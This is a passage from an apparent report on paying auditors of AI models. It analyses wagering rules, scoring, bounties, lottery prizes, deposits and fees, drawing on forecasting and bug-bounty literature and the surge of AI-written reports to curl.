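| PubMedQA (biomedical research; four copies of one model, one of which sees the relevant abstract) | 71.7% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.0% |

Wagering came within 1.5 percentage points of the central method on all four sets, but on MMLU and ARC-Challenge it did no better than using the strongest model for every question. It was most useful on PubMedQA, where the copy with the abstract changed from question to question. The networks learned to stake heavily when their copy had the abstract and almost nothing otherwise. With eight copies, equal weighting fell to 67.2% while wagering stayed at 87.1%.

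The fifth set, BayesX, consists of artificial forecasting problems in which the evidence often makes a well-informed forecast less certain. Weighting the models by their apparent confidence did worse than weighting them equally, because the uninformed models gave more confident forecasts. Wagering did much better than either, though its performance relative to the central method declined as the number of models grew from four to twelve. An auditor who has studied a finding carefully may likewise conclude that it has only an even chance of reproducing.

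Luo and colleagues define b as either the average of the rivals' scores or the score of the rivals' average forecast. The guarantees below hold for participants who care only about their expected payoff.

| Property | Original rule | New rule, first version | New rule, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report is best | If rivals' bets carry no information about the outcome | Always | Always |
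| Payoffs sum to zero | Yes | No | No |
| Somebody can make a sure profit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Best stake | All or nothing | Proportional to expected advantage | Proportional to expected advantage |

Because the payoffs no longer sum to zero, the principal may have to add money. With the settings in the experiments, the principal never owes more than half a unit per question, or $50 in the example, however many participants there are. The second version has a drawback too, because a rival who becomes more accurate can raise another participant's expected payoff.

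The experiments tested how well the models chose their stakes, but not whether they were honest, because the models could not change their predictions to win more. The results also provide little evidence about who would keep taking part. On MedMCQA, two of the four models lost money on average. On MMLU, all four averages were negative, though two were too uncertain to rule out breaking even. The training method encouraged the models to keep betting, whereas human auditors with the same results would probably have stopped.

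### Limited wealth and aversion to risk

Expected winnings depend on how much an auditor can afford to stake. If the first auditor has only $20 and the second stakes $1,000 on 50%, the first expects to gain about $3 instead of $8. If the principal weighted the two reports by stake, it would also put the flaw's chance of reproducing at 51%, almost ignoring the better-informed auditor. But the rule collects each report separately, and Lambert and colleagues note that the principal can weight people by their past accuracy instead.

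Large stakes may reflect a taste for gambling as much as knowledge. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four language models bet on the tournament's 104 matches at real odds. The models mostly picked the same winners, but their returns ranged from −18.1% to +10.3%, mainly because they differed in how much they staked and how much they considered the odds. Betting $100 on the market favourite in every match would have earned $1,041, more than any of the four models earned. The data cover one tournament in which favourites did unusually well, and the models bet against a bookmaker, not one another.

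Risk aversion also weakens the incentive to report honestly. The cautious auditor in the previous section valued a payment at its average minus $1 for every $10 of standard deviation. If 90% confident, that auditor would report 87% when the rival reports 50%, because a report closer to the rival's reduces the amount at risk. An auditor who deducted $5 instead of $1 would report 75%.

One solution is to pay in lottery tickets. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that when there is a single prize, everyone prefers a higher chance of winning it, however they feel about risk. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) applies this idea to wagers. Each auditor receives tickets in proportion to what the ordinary rule would have paid back, and the winning ticket takes all the stakes. In the example, the first auditor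 would have a 56% chance of winning the $200 if the flaw reproduces and a 36% chance if it doesn't.

Under this rule, even cautious auditors do best by reporting honestly, but fewer of them will want to take part. The first auditor still expects to gain $8, but loses the whole $100 stake 46% of the time, whereas they could never lose more than $28 under the ordinary rule. By the same measure of caution, the lottery is worth about −$2 to the cautious auditor and the ordinary wager about +$7.

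The small losses under the ordinary rule seem more like an advantage in an audit, since its purpose is to get information about flaws, not to satisfy people who want to gamble. Chen, Liu and Wang consider them a defect because two people who disagree strongly would still want to make a side bet. They cite a proof that no rule without randomness can encourage honest reports, need no subsidy and be worth joining while also removing the appeal of side bets.

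### Who decides whether the flaw is real

A wager needs an outcome that auditors trust. If the principal runs a fixed test, auditors can allow for its imperfections. The earlier attack that works 40% of the time passes the five-in-ten test 37% of the time, so an auditor who knows its true success rate should report a 37% chance of passing.

When a judge settles the wager, auditors bet on whether the judge will accept the finding. The judge in earlier sections accepts 60% of real findings and 2% of worthless ones, so an auditor who is 90% sure that a finding is real should put the chance of acceptance at 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 54%. The principal then learns less about the flaw than the auditor knows.

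If the principal knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them. Chen, Liu and Wang use this kind of correction in what they call surrogate wagering, which adjusts the scores so that participants earn, on average, what they would have earned if the judge never made mistakes. In the two-auditor example, with reports of 90% and 50% that the finding is real, the first auditor now receives about $39.60 if the judge accepts the finding and loses about $29.40 if the judge rejects it. On average, a real finding then earns 0.6 × $39.60 − 0.4 × $29.40 = $12 and a worthless one loses $28, as in the original example.

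The correction fails if the judge's error rate varies between findings, for instance because a fluent report is more persuasive. It also doesn't help when there is no right answer to compare the judge with, as in some disputes over whether a model's output is harmful, and auditors would then be betting on the judge's opinions.

With wagers alone, as with a fixed pot, the principal saves no money by rejecting a valid finding. Letting auditors settle one another's claims creates a different conflict of interest. In the two-auditor example, the first auditor is $40 better off if the flaw is ruled reproducible, so nobody with a stake in a finding should help judge it.

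## Combining a bounty with wagers and a limited number of winners

In the two-auditor example, wagers returned only $8 on average for an investigation that cost $30. The principal has to supply the rest, and how it does so affects who investigates and what they report. It can pay every entrant a flat sum, pay each auditor in proportion to their score, or pay only the k auditors with the highest scores.

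Two recent papers come close to covering a bounty, wagers and a limited number of winners in one model. In *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026), auditors stake money and vote on "skills", which are add-ons that give a language model new abilities. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and those on the losing side forfeit part of their stake. In a simulation of 600 rounds with 15 honest and 5 malicious auditors, the malicious auditors lost nearly everything. But the analysis of a single round assumes that when one auditor votes, the other 19 vote truthfully. Because the rule rewards agreement with the verdict, an auditor who expected the others to vote wrongly would earn more by voting with them. The auditors also don't state probabilities.

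Zanolini and Le combine a sponsor's budget with a fee for each submission, but their contestants improve shared code and don't bet on stated probabilities either. Most conclusions about the full combination are therefore inferences from theories of its parts.

### Three ways to add a bounty

The two auditors each stake $100, and both initially think the flaw has a 50% chance of reproducing. The first can spend $30 on an investigation that will move their estimate to either 90% or 10%, with equal likelihood. This raises their expected score from 0.75 to 0.91. With these equal stakes, the wager pays $50 for each point by which one auditor outscores the other, so an advantage of 0.16 is worth $8, which is less than the investigation costs.

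Suppose the principal pays each entrant a flat $22 to close the gap. An auditor who investigates then breaks even, but one who reports 50% without investigating keeps the $22 if the rival does the same. A flat sum can't make investigation worthwhile, because auditors receive it whatever they report. It can persuade an uninformed rival to stay and lose $8 on average to the investigator, but that $8 then comes from the principal.

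A bounty proportional to the score does reward investigation. At $137.50 per point, the extra 0.16 earns $22, which together with the $8 from the wager covers the $30 cost. But an auditor who reports 50% without investigating scores 0.75 and collects about $103. On average, the principal pays the two auditors $228 in total to get one $30 investigation.

One remedy is to pay only for the part of the score above 0.75, but the principal would then have to collect more than the $100 stake in advance. The uninformed auditor gets nothing, and the investigator's expected bounty is $22. If the investigator is wrong, however, the score is 0.19, so the bounty becomes a charge of $77. The wager costs another $28, bringing the loss to $105, which exceeds the stake and does not include the $30 already spent. An auditor who reported 100% and was wrong would lose about $141.

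The uninformed rival has no reason to stay under this rule, since a report of 50% earns no bounty and loses $8 on the wager. Once the rival leaves, the bounty has to cover the whole $30, so the rate must rise to $187.50 per point. The principal also needs this higher rate if it wants both auditors to investigate, because their winnings from each other then average zero.

A fixed deduction of 0.75 is right only for claims that start at 50%. If everybody already knows that a flaw has a 95% chance of reproducing, a report of 95% scores 0.9525 on average. After the deduction, at $137.50 per point, an auditor would earn about $28 for reporting what everybody already knows. The principal should instead publish its own estimate for each claim and deduct the score of that estimate. Anyone who repeats the estimate then earns nothing, whatever the outcome. In effect, the principal takes the place of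 the uninformed rival and bets against each auditor.

Forecasting platforms have a similar problem when they rank people by their average score. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that forecasters can do best by skipping uncertain questions, even when they know the exact probability. Someone with an average score of 0.84 should skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%. In an audit, the uncertain claims would often be the ones that most need attention.

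### Bounties that never take money back

Many auditors would refuse to risk $105. However, Zanolini and Le prove that, under their assumptions about noise, any rule that never takes money back and pays for real improvements also pays something on average for a change that does nothing. Forecasts have a similar problem, because an auditor who knows nothing can copy the sort of report an informed auditor would make and will sometimes be right.

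The principal can still pay uninformed auditors much less than $103. Suppose it keeps the wagers but replaces the score-based bounty with $55 for anyone whose report is on the correct side of 50%, and half that for a report of exactly 50%. The investigator earns $49.50 on average and the uninformed auditor $27.50, a difference of $22. In this example, any bounty that motivates the investigation and never takes money back must pay an uninformed auditor at least $27.50. The $55 bounty pays the same for a report of 70% as for one of 90%, but the wagers don't, so honest reporting is still best.

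The next table compares these bounties when both auditors stay and only the first could investigate. The last column excludes the $30 cost.

| Bounty | Is investigating worthwhile? | Average bounty for a report of 50% | Principal's average outlay | Investigator's loss when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22 for each entrant | No | $22 | $44 | $6 |
| $137.50 per score point | Just | $103 | $228 | $2 |
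| $137.50 per point above 0.75 | Just | $0 | $22 | $105 |
| $55 for the correct side of 50% | Just | $27.50 | $77 | $28 |

Luo and colleagues' wagering rule for language models can also serve as a bounty, because the principal covers any deficit. To make the $30 investigation worthwhile, the principal would have to raise the unit of stake from $100 to about $2,340. The investigator would then stake $375, gain $60 when right and lose $240 when wrong. Uninformed auditors would again get nothing, but the investigator would bear more than twice the risk.

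### How a top prize defeats honest wagering

Suppose the principal adds a $1,000 prize for the highest score. The first auditor believes that a flaw has a 70% chance of reproducing and expects the rival to report 80%. If the first auditor honestly reports 70%, that report is closer to the outcome than the rival's only when the flaw doesn't reproduce, so the auditor has a 30% chance of winning the prize. Reporting 81% raises that chance to 70%, because the report is then closer whenever the flaw does reproduce.

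The wagers are supposed to discourage such misreporting, but with $100 stakes, reporting 81% instead of 70% costs an auditor only about 60 cents on average and raises the expected prize by $400. Each auditor would have to stake about $80,000 before honest reporting became the better choice.

Contestants do behave this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 Kaggle competition to predict basketball results. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

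Changing the scoring formula can't fully solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a competition that picks its winner without randomness can't always make the honest report strictly better than every alternative. An auditor can report any of infinitely many probabilities, but such a competition has only finitely many possible results, so some different reports must lead to the same results.

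*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) works out how far the exaggeration goes when two people compete over a single event. In the example without wagers, its result implies that the investigator reports 100% or 0% instead of 90% or 10%, and the uninformed rival picks 0% or 100% at random. The investigator wins 70% of the time. The principal learns which outcome the investigator thinks more likely, but can't tell how confident the investigator is, or even which of the two has investigated.

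Exaggeration doesn't always make the combined forecast worse. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average is more accurate with strategic forecasts than with honest ones. But they add that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average and can make use of honest reports.

### Many claims don't guarantee honesty

Monroe and colleagues show that a contestant who is far ahead may misreport in the opposite direction to protect the lead, even when people forecast many events. This challenges the common view that incentives to misreport fade over many events because luck averages out.

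Suppose an auditor has investigated ten claims and is 90% sure how each will turn out, while the only rival reports 50% on all of them. The prize goes to the higher total score. If the auditor reports honestly, seven correct predictions give a tie and eight a win. If the auditor reports only 70% confidence in each prediction, six correct predictions give a tie and seven a win. This raises the auditor's chance of taking the prize from 95.9% to 99.3%, assuming a random draw settles ties.

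Monroe and colleagues prove that, with at least 32 such claims, an auditor does better by moving every report 20 percentage points towards 50% than by staying very close to the truth, provided the rivals report roughly what they believe. Adding more claims doesn't remove this incentive to misreport. The gain is tiny, however, because an honest auditor with 32 claims already wins more than 99.9% of the time. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium here, but an auditor who disliked lying even slightly might well report honestly.

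They also find that two contestants will report approximately what they believe if each has a chance of winning and is uncertain enough about the other's reports. This is more likely when there aren't too many events, since after many events the weaker contestant may no longer have a chance of winning.

### Prizes by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues restore honesty by letting scores determine each person's chance of winning. For one claim and n auditors, auditor i wins with probability

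1/n + (1/n) × (sᵢ − the average score of the others)

Here sᵢ is auditor i's score. Everybody starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with their performance relative to the others. No chance can be negative because scores lie between 0 and 1, and the chances always add up to one. As with ordinary wagers, an auditor can't change the others' scores and so does best by reporting honestly. Here, unlike with ordinary wagers, this remains true even when rivals' reports carry information about the outcome.

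The auditor who believes 70% and faces a report of 80% wins 50.5% of the time by truthfully reporting 70% and about 49.9% of the time by reporting 81%. Exaggerating now lowers the expected prize by about $6 instead of raising it by $400.

The lottery also rewards skill only weakly. In the investigation example, the first auditor wins 58% of the time if they investigate and 50% if they don't. The next table leaves out the wagers and shows how large a prize would cover the $30 cost.

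| Winner | Investigator's chance of winning | Chance without investigating | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if both reported honestly | 90% | 50% | $75 |
| Highest score, with exaggeration | 70% | 50% | $150 |
| Drawn by lottery | 58% | 50% | $375 |

Restoring the $100 wagers reduces the lottery prize to $275, but the uninformed rival still expects to collect about $116 of it.

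### How many claims a lottery needs

With many claims, the principal can run a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. Witkowski and colleagues prove that auditors still do best by reporting honestly if they think learning about one claim would tell them nothing about another. As the number of independent claims grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%.

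This happens slowly. In the ten-claim example, the informed auditor would win most of the lotteries, or tie and win the random draw, only 69% of the time. Choosing the highest total score would pick that auditor 95.9% of the time if both reported honestly. Matching that rate with lotteries would take slightly more than 100 claims.

Frongillo and colleagues calculate how many events guarantee a good choice in any competition of this kind. They define accuracy as 1 minus the average squared distance between a forecaster's probabilities and the true ones. The next table uses their formulas to show how many events are enough for a 95% chance of picking a forecaster whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best.

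| Way of choosing the winner | 10 auditors | 100 auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total score, if everyone reports honestly | 1,060 events | 1,520 events |
| Most lotteries won | 29,600 events | 444,000 events |

With 100 people, their guarantee for the lotteries requires about 40 times fewer events than the original guarantee by Witkowski and colleagues, but that is still far more than an audit could provide, since the DEF CON event produced 200 reports. These guarantees cover the worst case, so a real competition might need far fewer events.

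Frongillo and colleagues also prove that such lotteries cannot avoid part of the difficulty. If one auditor is always right and 99 are always wrong, the perfect auditor wins each lottery with probability 2%, and each of the others with just under 1%. Unless there are enough claims, one of the 99 will probably win more lotteries than the perfect auditor by luck. For large groups, the number of claims needed grows slightly faster than the number of auditors.

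One proposed compromise borrows from machine learning. The principal still chooses the winner at random, but makes each auditor's chance depend smoothly on their total score, so a small change in one report has only a small effect on the result. Auditors may shade their reports a little, but any report further from their belief than a set margin is worse for them than some alternative, whatever their rivals do. The number of events needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of auditors, as it does when everybody is honest.

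### Scoring auditors against their peers

Organisers have been reluctant to choose winners at random. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, say they know of no significant competition that has used either kind of lottery. They trace the problem to noise in the outcomes. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% scores very badly, while one who recklessly said 90% scores very well.

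WOMAC therefore scores each person against a combination of the other people's forecasts. To score an auditor on one claim, the organiser uses the remaining claims to find the weighting of the other auditors' reports that best fits their outcomes. The organiser then applies this weighting to the others' reports on this claim and measures how far the auditor's report is from the weighted combination. A simpler version uses the average report of the most accurate few per cent of forecasters. If that average were 4% in the example, the forecaster who said 6% would lose almost nothing.

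The theory behind WOMAC supports it only indirectly. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how forecasts vary around the truth, competitions without randomness can make honesty an equilibrium if they score people against the true probabilities. They also show that a less noisy standard makes the best forecaster more likely to win. But WOMAC scores people against the combined forecast, which is only an estimate of the truth, and Srinivasan and colleagues don't prove that people report honestly in that case.

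In experiments with data from real forecasting competitions, WOMAC predicted people's scores and ranks on new questions better than the usual method did. The experiments tested how well WOMAC measures skill, so they don't show how people would change their reports if it decided who won the money.

In audits, WOMAC can also penalize an auditor for knowing something that nobody else knows, even though the principal wants to reward such auditors. This problem matters less in ordinary forecasting. Suppose one auditor discovers an obscure flaw and reports a 95% chance that it will reproduce, while everyone else says about 10%. If the flaw reproduces, ordinary scoring deducts 0.0025 from the auditor's score. WOMAC would deduct 0.72 because it would compare the report with an estimate of 10%.

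A principal can often reduce the noise more directly by running an attack many times. The principal could ask auditors to predict the attack's success rate, rather than whether it will pass one test, then measure that rate in 1,000 runs and pay whoever comes closest. The measurement would usually be within three percentage points of the true rate. If one auditor reports 70% and another reports 80%, the first wins whenever the measured rate is below 75%. If the first auditor reported 81% instead, they would win only when the measured rate was above 80.5%.

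This combination works best when auditors have good evidence. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which three people try to give the closest estimate of a number, knowing only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three report 0.5, each wins a third of the time, but if one of them switches to 0.49, that person wins nearly half the time.

### Raising the number of winners

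No published theorem seems to establish how the number of winners changes exaggeration in this setting, but for a single claim the effect can be found by counting. With k prizes, the k highest reports win if the flaw reproduces, and the k lowest win if it doesn't. If ten auditors compete for three prizes, the four with the middle reports can never win, so they have a reason to exaggerate. If there are six prizes, the two with the middle reports always win, so every auditor has a reason to aim for the middle.

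Adding prizes can lead auditors to understate their confidence instead of exaggerating it. Suppose an auditor thinks an outcome is 90% likely, two rivals report 30% and 80%, and there are two equal prizes. If the auditor reports 90%, they have a 90% chance of winning a prize, but if they report 70%, they are certain to win one.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecasting tournament with prizes for the top three, 30 other participants, and five questions, each about a quantity, such as a date. A forecaster who knew the exact probability distribution for every question placed in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting honestly. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Each figure comes from 5,000 simulated tournaments, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Choosing the best of many distortions probably exaggerates it slightly, though.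 The advantage of distorting a single answer became much smaller after about ten questions.

They also argue that prizes for relative accuracy discourage people from sharing what they know. Nine of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, had commented on at most 21% of the questions they answered. Leaderboard incentives may not be the only reason they commented so little, but an audit that rewards rank would give auditors the same motive to withhold evidence from one another.

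The number of prizes also affects how much of the pot goes to auditors who know nothing. Suppose only one of ten auditors can investigate, nobody wagers, and the principal divides the pot equally among the k highest scorers. The next table shows how large the pot must be to make the $30 investigation worthwhile. In the cases where the other nine exaggerate, the investigator does too.

| Payment rule | Reports of the other nine auditors | Pot needed | Share paid to the other nine |
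|---|---|---|---|
| One prize | 50% | $38 | 10% |
| Three prizes | 50% | $150 | 70% |
| One prize | 0% or 100% at random | $376 | 82% |
| Three prizes | 0% or 100% at random | $392 | 82% |
| One prize drawn by lottery | 50% | $1,875 | 88% |

If everyone reported honestly, going from one prize to three would quadruple the pot required. But the other nine auditors have good reason to exaggerate, and once they do, three prizes require a pot only about 4% larger than one prize does. Having three prizes also reduces the standard deviation of the investigator's winnings from about $144 to $65. A principal that has already accepted exaggerated reports may therefore prefer three prizes, because cautious auditors will be more willing to investigate.

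If the principal split a lottery prize into three separate draws for a third of the money each, auditors who care only about average earnings would still report honestly, but a cautious auditor might not, because winning at least one prize may matter more to them than winning all three.

Uninformed entrants are a bigger problem than the choice between one prize and three. With 100 entrants instead of ten, the single prize would have to rise to about $3,750 if entrants exaggerate, and the lottery prize would have to rise to $18,750. Paying for improvement on the principal's estimate would still cost $30 on average, because entrants who repeat that estimate receive nothing. But this rule requires auditors to put up money, and some skilled auditors will refuse.

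A principal that wants to advertise a large prize can award it for accepted findings, so that it doesn't tempt auditors to misstate probabilities. Code4rena adds two bonuses to its payments per finding, each worth 10% of the pool for high- and medium-severity bugs. One goes to whoever reports the most valid bugs, and the other to whoever reports the most valid bugs that nobody else found. An AI developer could copy this arrangement and have auditors bet separately against its own estimate of the probability that each flaw will reproduce. At $187.50 per point, an auditor betting against an estimate of 50% would need to deposit about $141 for each claim and could win at most about $47.

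## Fees and deposits that deter worthless submissions

Auditors must put a probability on every claim to bet against the principal's estimate. A simpler charge is a fixed deposit that the auditor pays with each submission. The principal returns the deposit along with the bounty if the submission is accepted, and keeps the deposit otherwise.

### How large the deposit must be

Let B be the bounty, d the deposit, f the false acceptance rate and c the cost of preparing a worthless submission. Someone who sends one wins B with probability f, loses d with probability 1 − f and spends c either way. On average, the submission loses money if

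d > (fB − c) / (1 − f)

The deposit must also leave enough for honest auditors. If the principal accepts a real finding with probability h, and finding and documenting it costs C, an honest auditor takes part only if

hB − (1 − h)d ≥ C

In the running example, the bounty is $5,000, and the principal accepts 60% of real findings and 2% of worthless ones. AI tools make a plausible report almost free to write, so we treat that cost, c, as zero. A worthless report then earns an average of $100 in bounties and forfeits the deposit 98% of the time, so the deposit must exceed $100 / 0.98, or about $102, to deter it. An honest auditor forfeits the deposit on 40% of real findings, which costs about $41 per finding on average.

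A deposit therefore largely solves the problem of larger bounties attracting worthless reports along with skilled auditors. Suppose the principal raises the bounty to $10,000 because a real finding takes $4,000 of work. A deposit of just over $204 makes worthless reports unprofitable and still leaves the skilled auditor an expected profit of about $5,900.

The next table again uses the $5,000 bounty and varies the false acceptance rate. When c is zero and the deposit is at its minimum, an honest auditor expects B(h − f) / (1 − f) for a real finding.

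| False acceptance rate | Deposit must exceed | Average cost to an honest auditor | Expected pay for a real finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $102 | $41 | $2,959 |
| 5% | $263 | $105 | $2,895 |
| 10% | $556 | $222 | $2,778 |
| 20% | $1,250 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 40% | $3,333 | $1,333 | $1,667 |
| 60% | $7,500 | $3,000 | $0 |

Bounty programmes used to manage without deposits because c was high. If a convincing report took more than $100 worth of time to write, a 2% chance of $5,000 wasn't worth the trouble. Bram Cohen gives a similar explanation for the recent surge of bad reports in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*. He argues that reports with a 1% chance of being right used to be rare because thinking up an attack took much more work than checking it. He suggests a deposit of around $100. By the formula above, that would make a report with a 1% chance of acceptance unprofitable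 for any bounty below $9,900.

The formula assumes that people know their chances. Someone who trusts a chatbot and believes a worthless report has a 60% chance of acceptance will still put down $102. Cohen thinks most senders judge their chances more accurately, and that even the mostly bogus reports come from people who have tuned their tools until some fraction succeed. A deposit should work well against these people. It can't stop a sincere but mistaken sender the first time, though a reader commenting on Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* argued that losing the money would teach such senders not to believe AI reports.

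### When no deposit can separate real from worthless

If f equals h, a real finding and a worthless one have the same chance of acceptance. Before costs, both earn hB − (1 − h)d on average, so a larger deposit hurts both senders equally. This amount must be at least C to keep honest auditors and less than c to keep out worthless reports. Both conditions can hold only if C is less than c, meaning a real finding costs less to produce than a fake one. That might be true for someone who notices a flaw while using a model for something else, if a convincing fake would take days to build, though AI tools have made this less likely.

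When the acceptance rates differ only slightly, the deposit has to be expensive. In the earlier test, which requires five successes in ten runs, an attack that works 40% of the time passes so often that deterring it takes a deposit of about $2,900 if the bounty is $5,000. Somebody whose attack works exactly half the time would lose about $1,090 on average in forfeited deposits. With a hundred runs and a threshold of fifty, the necessary deposit falls to about $140 and the average loss to about $64. Where extra runs are cheap, the principal should improve the test before asking auditors for a larger deposit.

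### Deposits compared with fees

The principal can charge a fee for every submission, whether or not it is accepted. The fee deters worthless reports if it exceeds fB − c, which is $100 in the running example, slightly less than the deposit. But an honest auditor pays the whole fee every time, whereas the deposit costs them $41 on average. At a 20% false acceptance rate, the fee would be $1,000 and the deposit would cost an honest auditor $500 on average. A deposit is cheaper for honest auditors whenever the principal accepts real findings more often than worthless ones.

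A deposit gives the principal another reason to reject valid findings, since rejecting one saves the $5,000 bounty and brings in another $102. A fee doesn't have this effect because the principal keeps it either way, but a dishonest principal can still profit from fees. Cohen warns that scammers could set up bounties for fake projects full of security holes, collect the fees and refuse to pay anyone.

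One solution is to ensure the principal never receives the money. A reader of Cohen's post suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity. The blockchain project Ethereum requires anyone who reports a bug to first destroy a small amount of its currency, and gives no refunds. But destroying the money leaves nothing to pay reviewers. If each report costs $200 to review, a deposit of about $306 would cover the cost of reviewing worthless submissions and occasionally paying a bounty for one by mistake. The average cost to honest auditors would be $122.

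HackenProof's *Report Submission Requirements* describes both deposits and fees. Some programmes on this bounty platform charge for each report and set the amount themselves. In ordinary bounties, the charge is effectively a deposit, which HackenProof refunds if the report earns a bounty or duplicates another valid report. In its audits, the charge is a non-refundable fee.

A principal could also vary the fee with the severity an auditor claims. Ethereum's *Bug bounty* lists payments of up to $2,000 for a low-severity bug and up to $10,000 for a medium one. If 2% of worthless reports were accepted, deterring them would require fees of $40 and $200. Under a flat fee, auditors would pay nothing extra to claim the higher severity. Maintainers complain that reporters label everything critical.

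### Why noisy scores make some charge necessary

As the previous section noted, Zanolini and Le prove that in code contests with noisy scores, any payment rule that rewards real improvements and never takes money back also pays for useless changes on average. A principal running such a contest therefore cannot avoid charges by designing a better payment rule.

Suppose a useless change earned zero on average. Since no payment is negative, no loss can offset a gain, so the change must earn zero whatever scores it gets. But by luck it can get any scores that a real improvement might get. The payment depends only on the scores, so real improvements must earn zero as well.

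The proof holds for any pattern of errors in which every score is possible and scores vary continuously. It fails if the noise has a limit. For example, if no run could be off by more than 5 points, a useless change could never measure more than 10 points better than the current version, and the principal could safely pay for any larger measured gain.

Some audit findings raise the same problem, although this is an inference. An attack that works one time in ten will occasionally pass any test that a more reliable attack can pass, so a payment rule without charges must sometimes pay for it. A principal can avoid paying for a prompt that never works without charging anyone, because it will never record a success if it reads the outputs correctly.

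### Zanolini and Le's fee

Their remedy has two parts. The principal tests each change once to decide whether to accept it, then pays for the improvement measured in a fresh set of runs. It also charges every submission a fee of at least

b = p₀ × λ × s / √(2π)

Here p₀ is the probability that a useless change is accepted, λ is the price per point of measured improvement, and s is the standard deviation of the improvement measured in the fresh runs. The last factor, s / √(2π), is about 0.4s. The measured improvement from a useless change averages zero, but the principal pays for positive measurements and collects nothing for negative ones, so an accepted useless change is paid for about 0.4s points on average.

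In Zanolini and Le's main simulation, a useless change has a 15.9% chance of acceptance and earns about $388 on average if accepted, so the fee must be about $62 to deter it. If the principal refunds the fee on acceptance, the deposit formula gives about $73.

The fresh runs matter because an accepted change was probably lucky in the runs that got it accepted. If the principal based payment on those runs instead, the fee would have to be $236. Zanolini and Le calculate that with one such check, using a single run on each side and a price of $100 per point, the principal would have paid $8,480 for twenty submissions that only renamed a variable.

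Each simulated challenge had a $20,000 budget and 20 honest contestants, who submitted 40 changes in total. One more contestant then submitted 100 copies of the current best version, hoping some would score well by luck.

| Payment rule | Average profit from 100 useless submissions |
|---|---|
| Payment based on the runs that decided acceptance, no fee | $16,707 |
| Payment based on fresh runs, no fee | $6,172 |
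| Fresh runs and a fee of about $62 | −$5 |
| Fresh runs and a fee of about $93 | −$3,204 with noise resampled from real runs |
| Fresh runs and a fee of about $62, with useless changes twice as noisy as planned | $10,036 |

Zanolini and Le calculated the fee to make the average result about zero, so the result near zero only confirms the formula. The contestant still came out ahead in 46% of the challenges. Somebody with unlimited money could keep submitting until they were ahead and then stop, so the fee should be somewhat higher than b.

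The same fee works badly with rank-based prizes, because one lucky score can win a much larger sum. When the simulation used a single prize, three prizes or a raffle, the contestant kept between $5,711 and $13,822 after paying about $62 for each useless submission. Audit competitions that pay a few winners based on noisy measurements may have the same problem.

### What the fee assumes

The guarantee requires that:

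- whoever runs the tests is honest;
- errors are independent from run to run and follow a normal distribution;
- no submission is noisier than a limit the principal fixed in advance;
- the principal pays a fixed price for each point of measured improvement.

Departures from the normal distribution seem to matter least. When Zanolini and Le replaced the simulated errors with errors from their own training runs, luck was worth 3.2% more than the formula predicted at one noise level and 2.0% less at another.

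The limit on noise is the weakest assumption, and nothing enforces it. Contestants write the code that the principal tests, so they can make its scores more variable, and the last row of the table shows how profitable this is. The principal could set the fee for the noisiest code it expects. But in Zanolini and Le's experiments, the noisiest version's scores varied about ten times as much as the quietest version's, and a fee high enough for it would take 84% of an honest contestant's average pay of $1,005, compared with about 12% for the ordinary fee.

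Even with the fee, the pot ended below zero in about 35% of the simulated challenges, and in 42% of those with less noisy scores. Useless submissions weren't the cause, since the proportion was about the same without them. The principal had promised a fixed price per point, set so that payments would match the budget on average, so it owed more than it had whenever contestants made more measured progress than expected. Scaling all payments down to fit the pot would solve this, but each contestant's pay would then depend on how many others succeeded.

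The noise limit is easier to satisfy in an audit if the principal controls the model and runs every attack itself. An auditor can still choose an unreliable attack, but the number of successes in ten runs can only vary between zero and ten.

### The flood of AI-written reports

The best-documented case of worthless submissions comes from curl, an open-source tool for transferring data. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, counted 477 reports, of which 73, or 15.4%, were real vulnerabilities. In January 2026, he said the confirmed rate had been above 15% in previous years but fell below 5% from 2025 onwards. For every real vulnerability, the maintainers therefore went from reading about six other reports to at least nineteen. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reported that seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours in January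 2026.

AI tools did not create the problem of worthless submissions. Of the 520 reports Stenberg counted after six years of curl's bounty, 442 were not confirmed vulnerabilities. He had marked only 11 as AI slop, and another 104 described ordinary bugs. O'Hare and Shepherd (2020), in *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification*, had already described low-quality submissions as a significant problem and blamed the race to report first. Stenberg also knows of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that led to corrections, according to Tsai in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

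Before giving up on the bounty, which ended on 31 January 2026, Stenberg tried several ways to deter bad reports without charging reporters. The Linux news site LWN reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat.

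Other programmes closed for similar reasons. *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program*, about a bounty for the cryptocurrency Zcash, cites speculative, duplicated and AI-hallucinated submissions that still required serious human attention. MakePlans' *Bug bounty* says reporters often ignored the company's follow-up questions. Closing a bounty removes the reward for worthless reports, but it also ends the pay for skilled auditors. An AI developer can't count on the goodwill that brings volunteers to an open-source project.

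### Submission limits and reputation requirements

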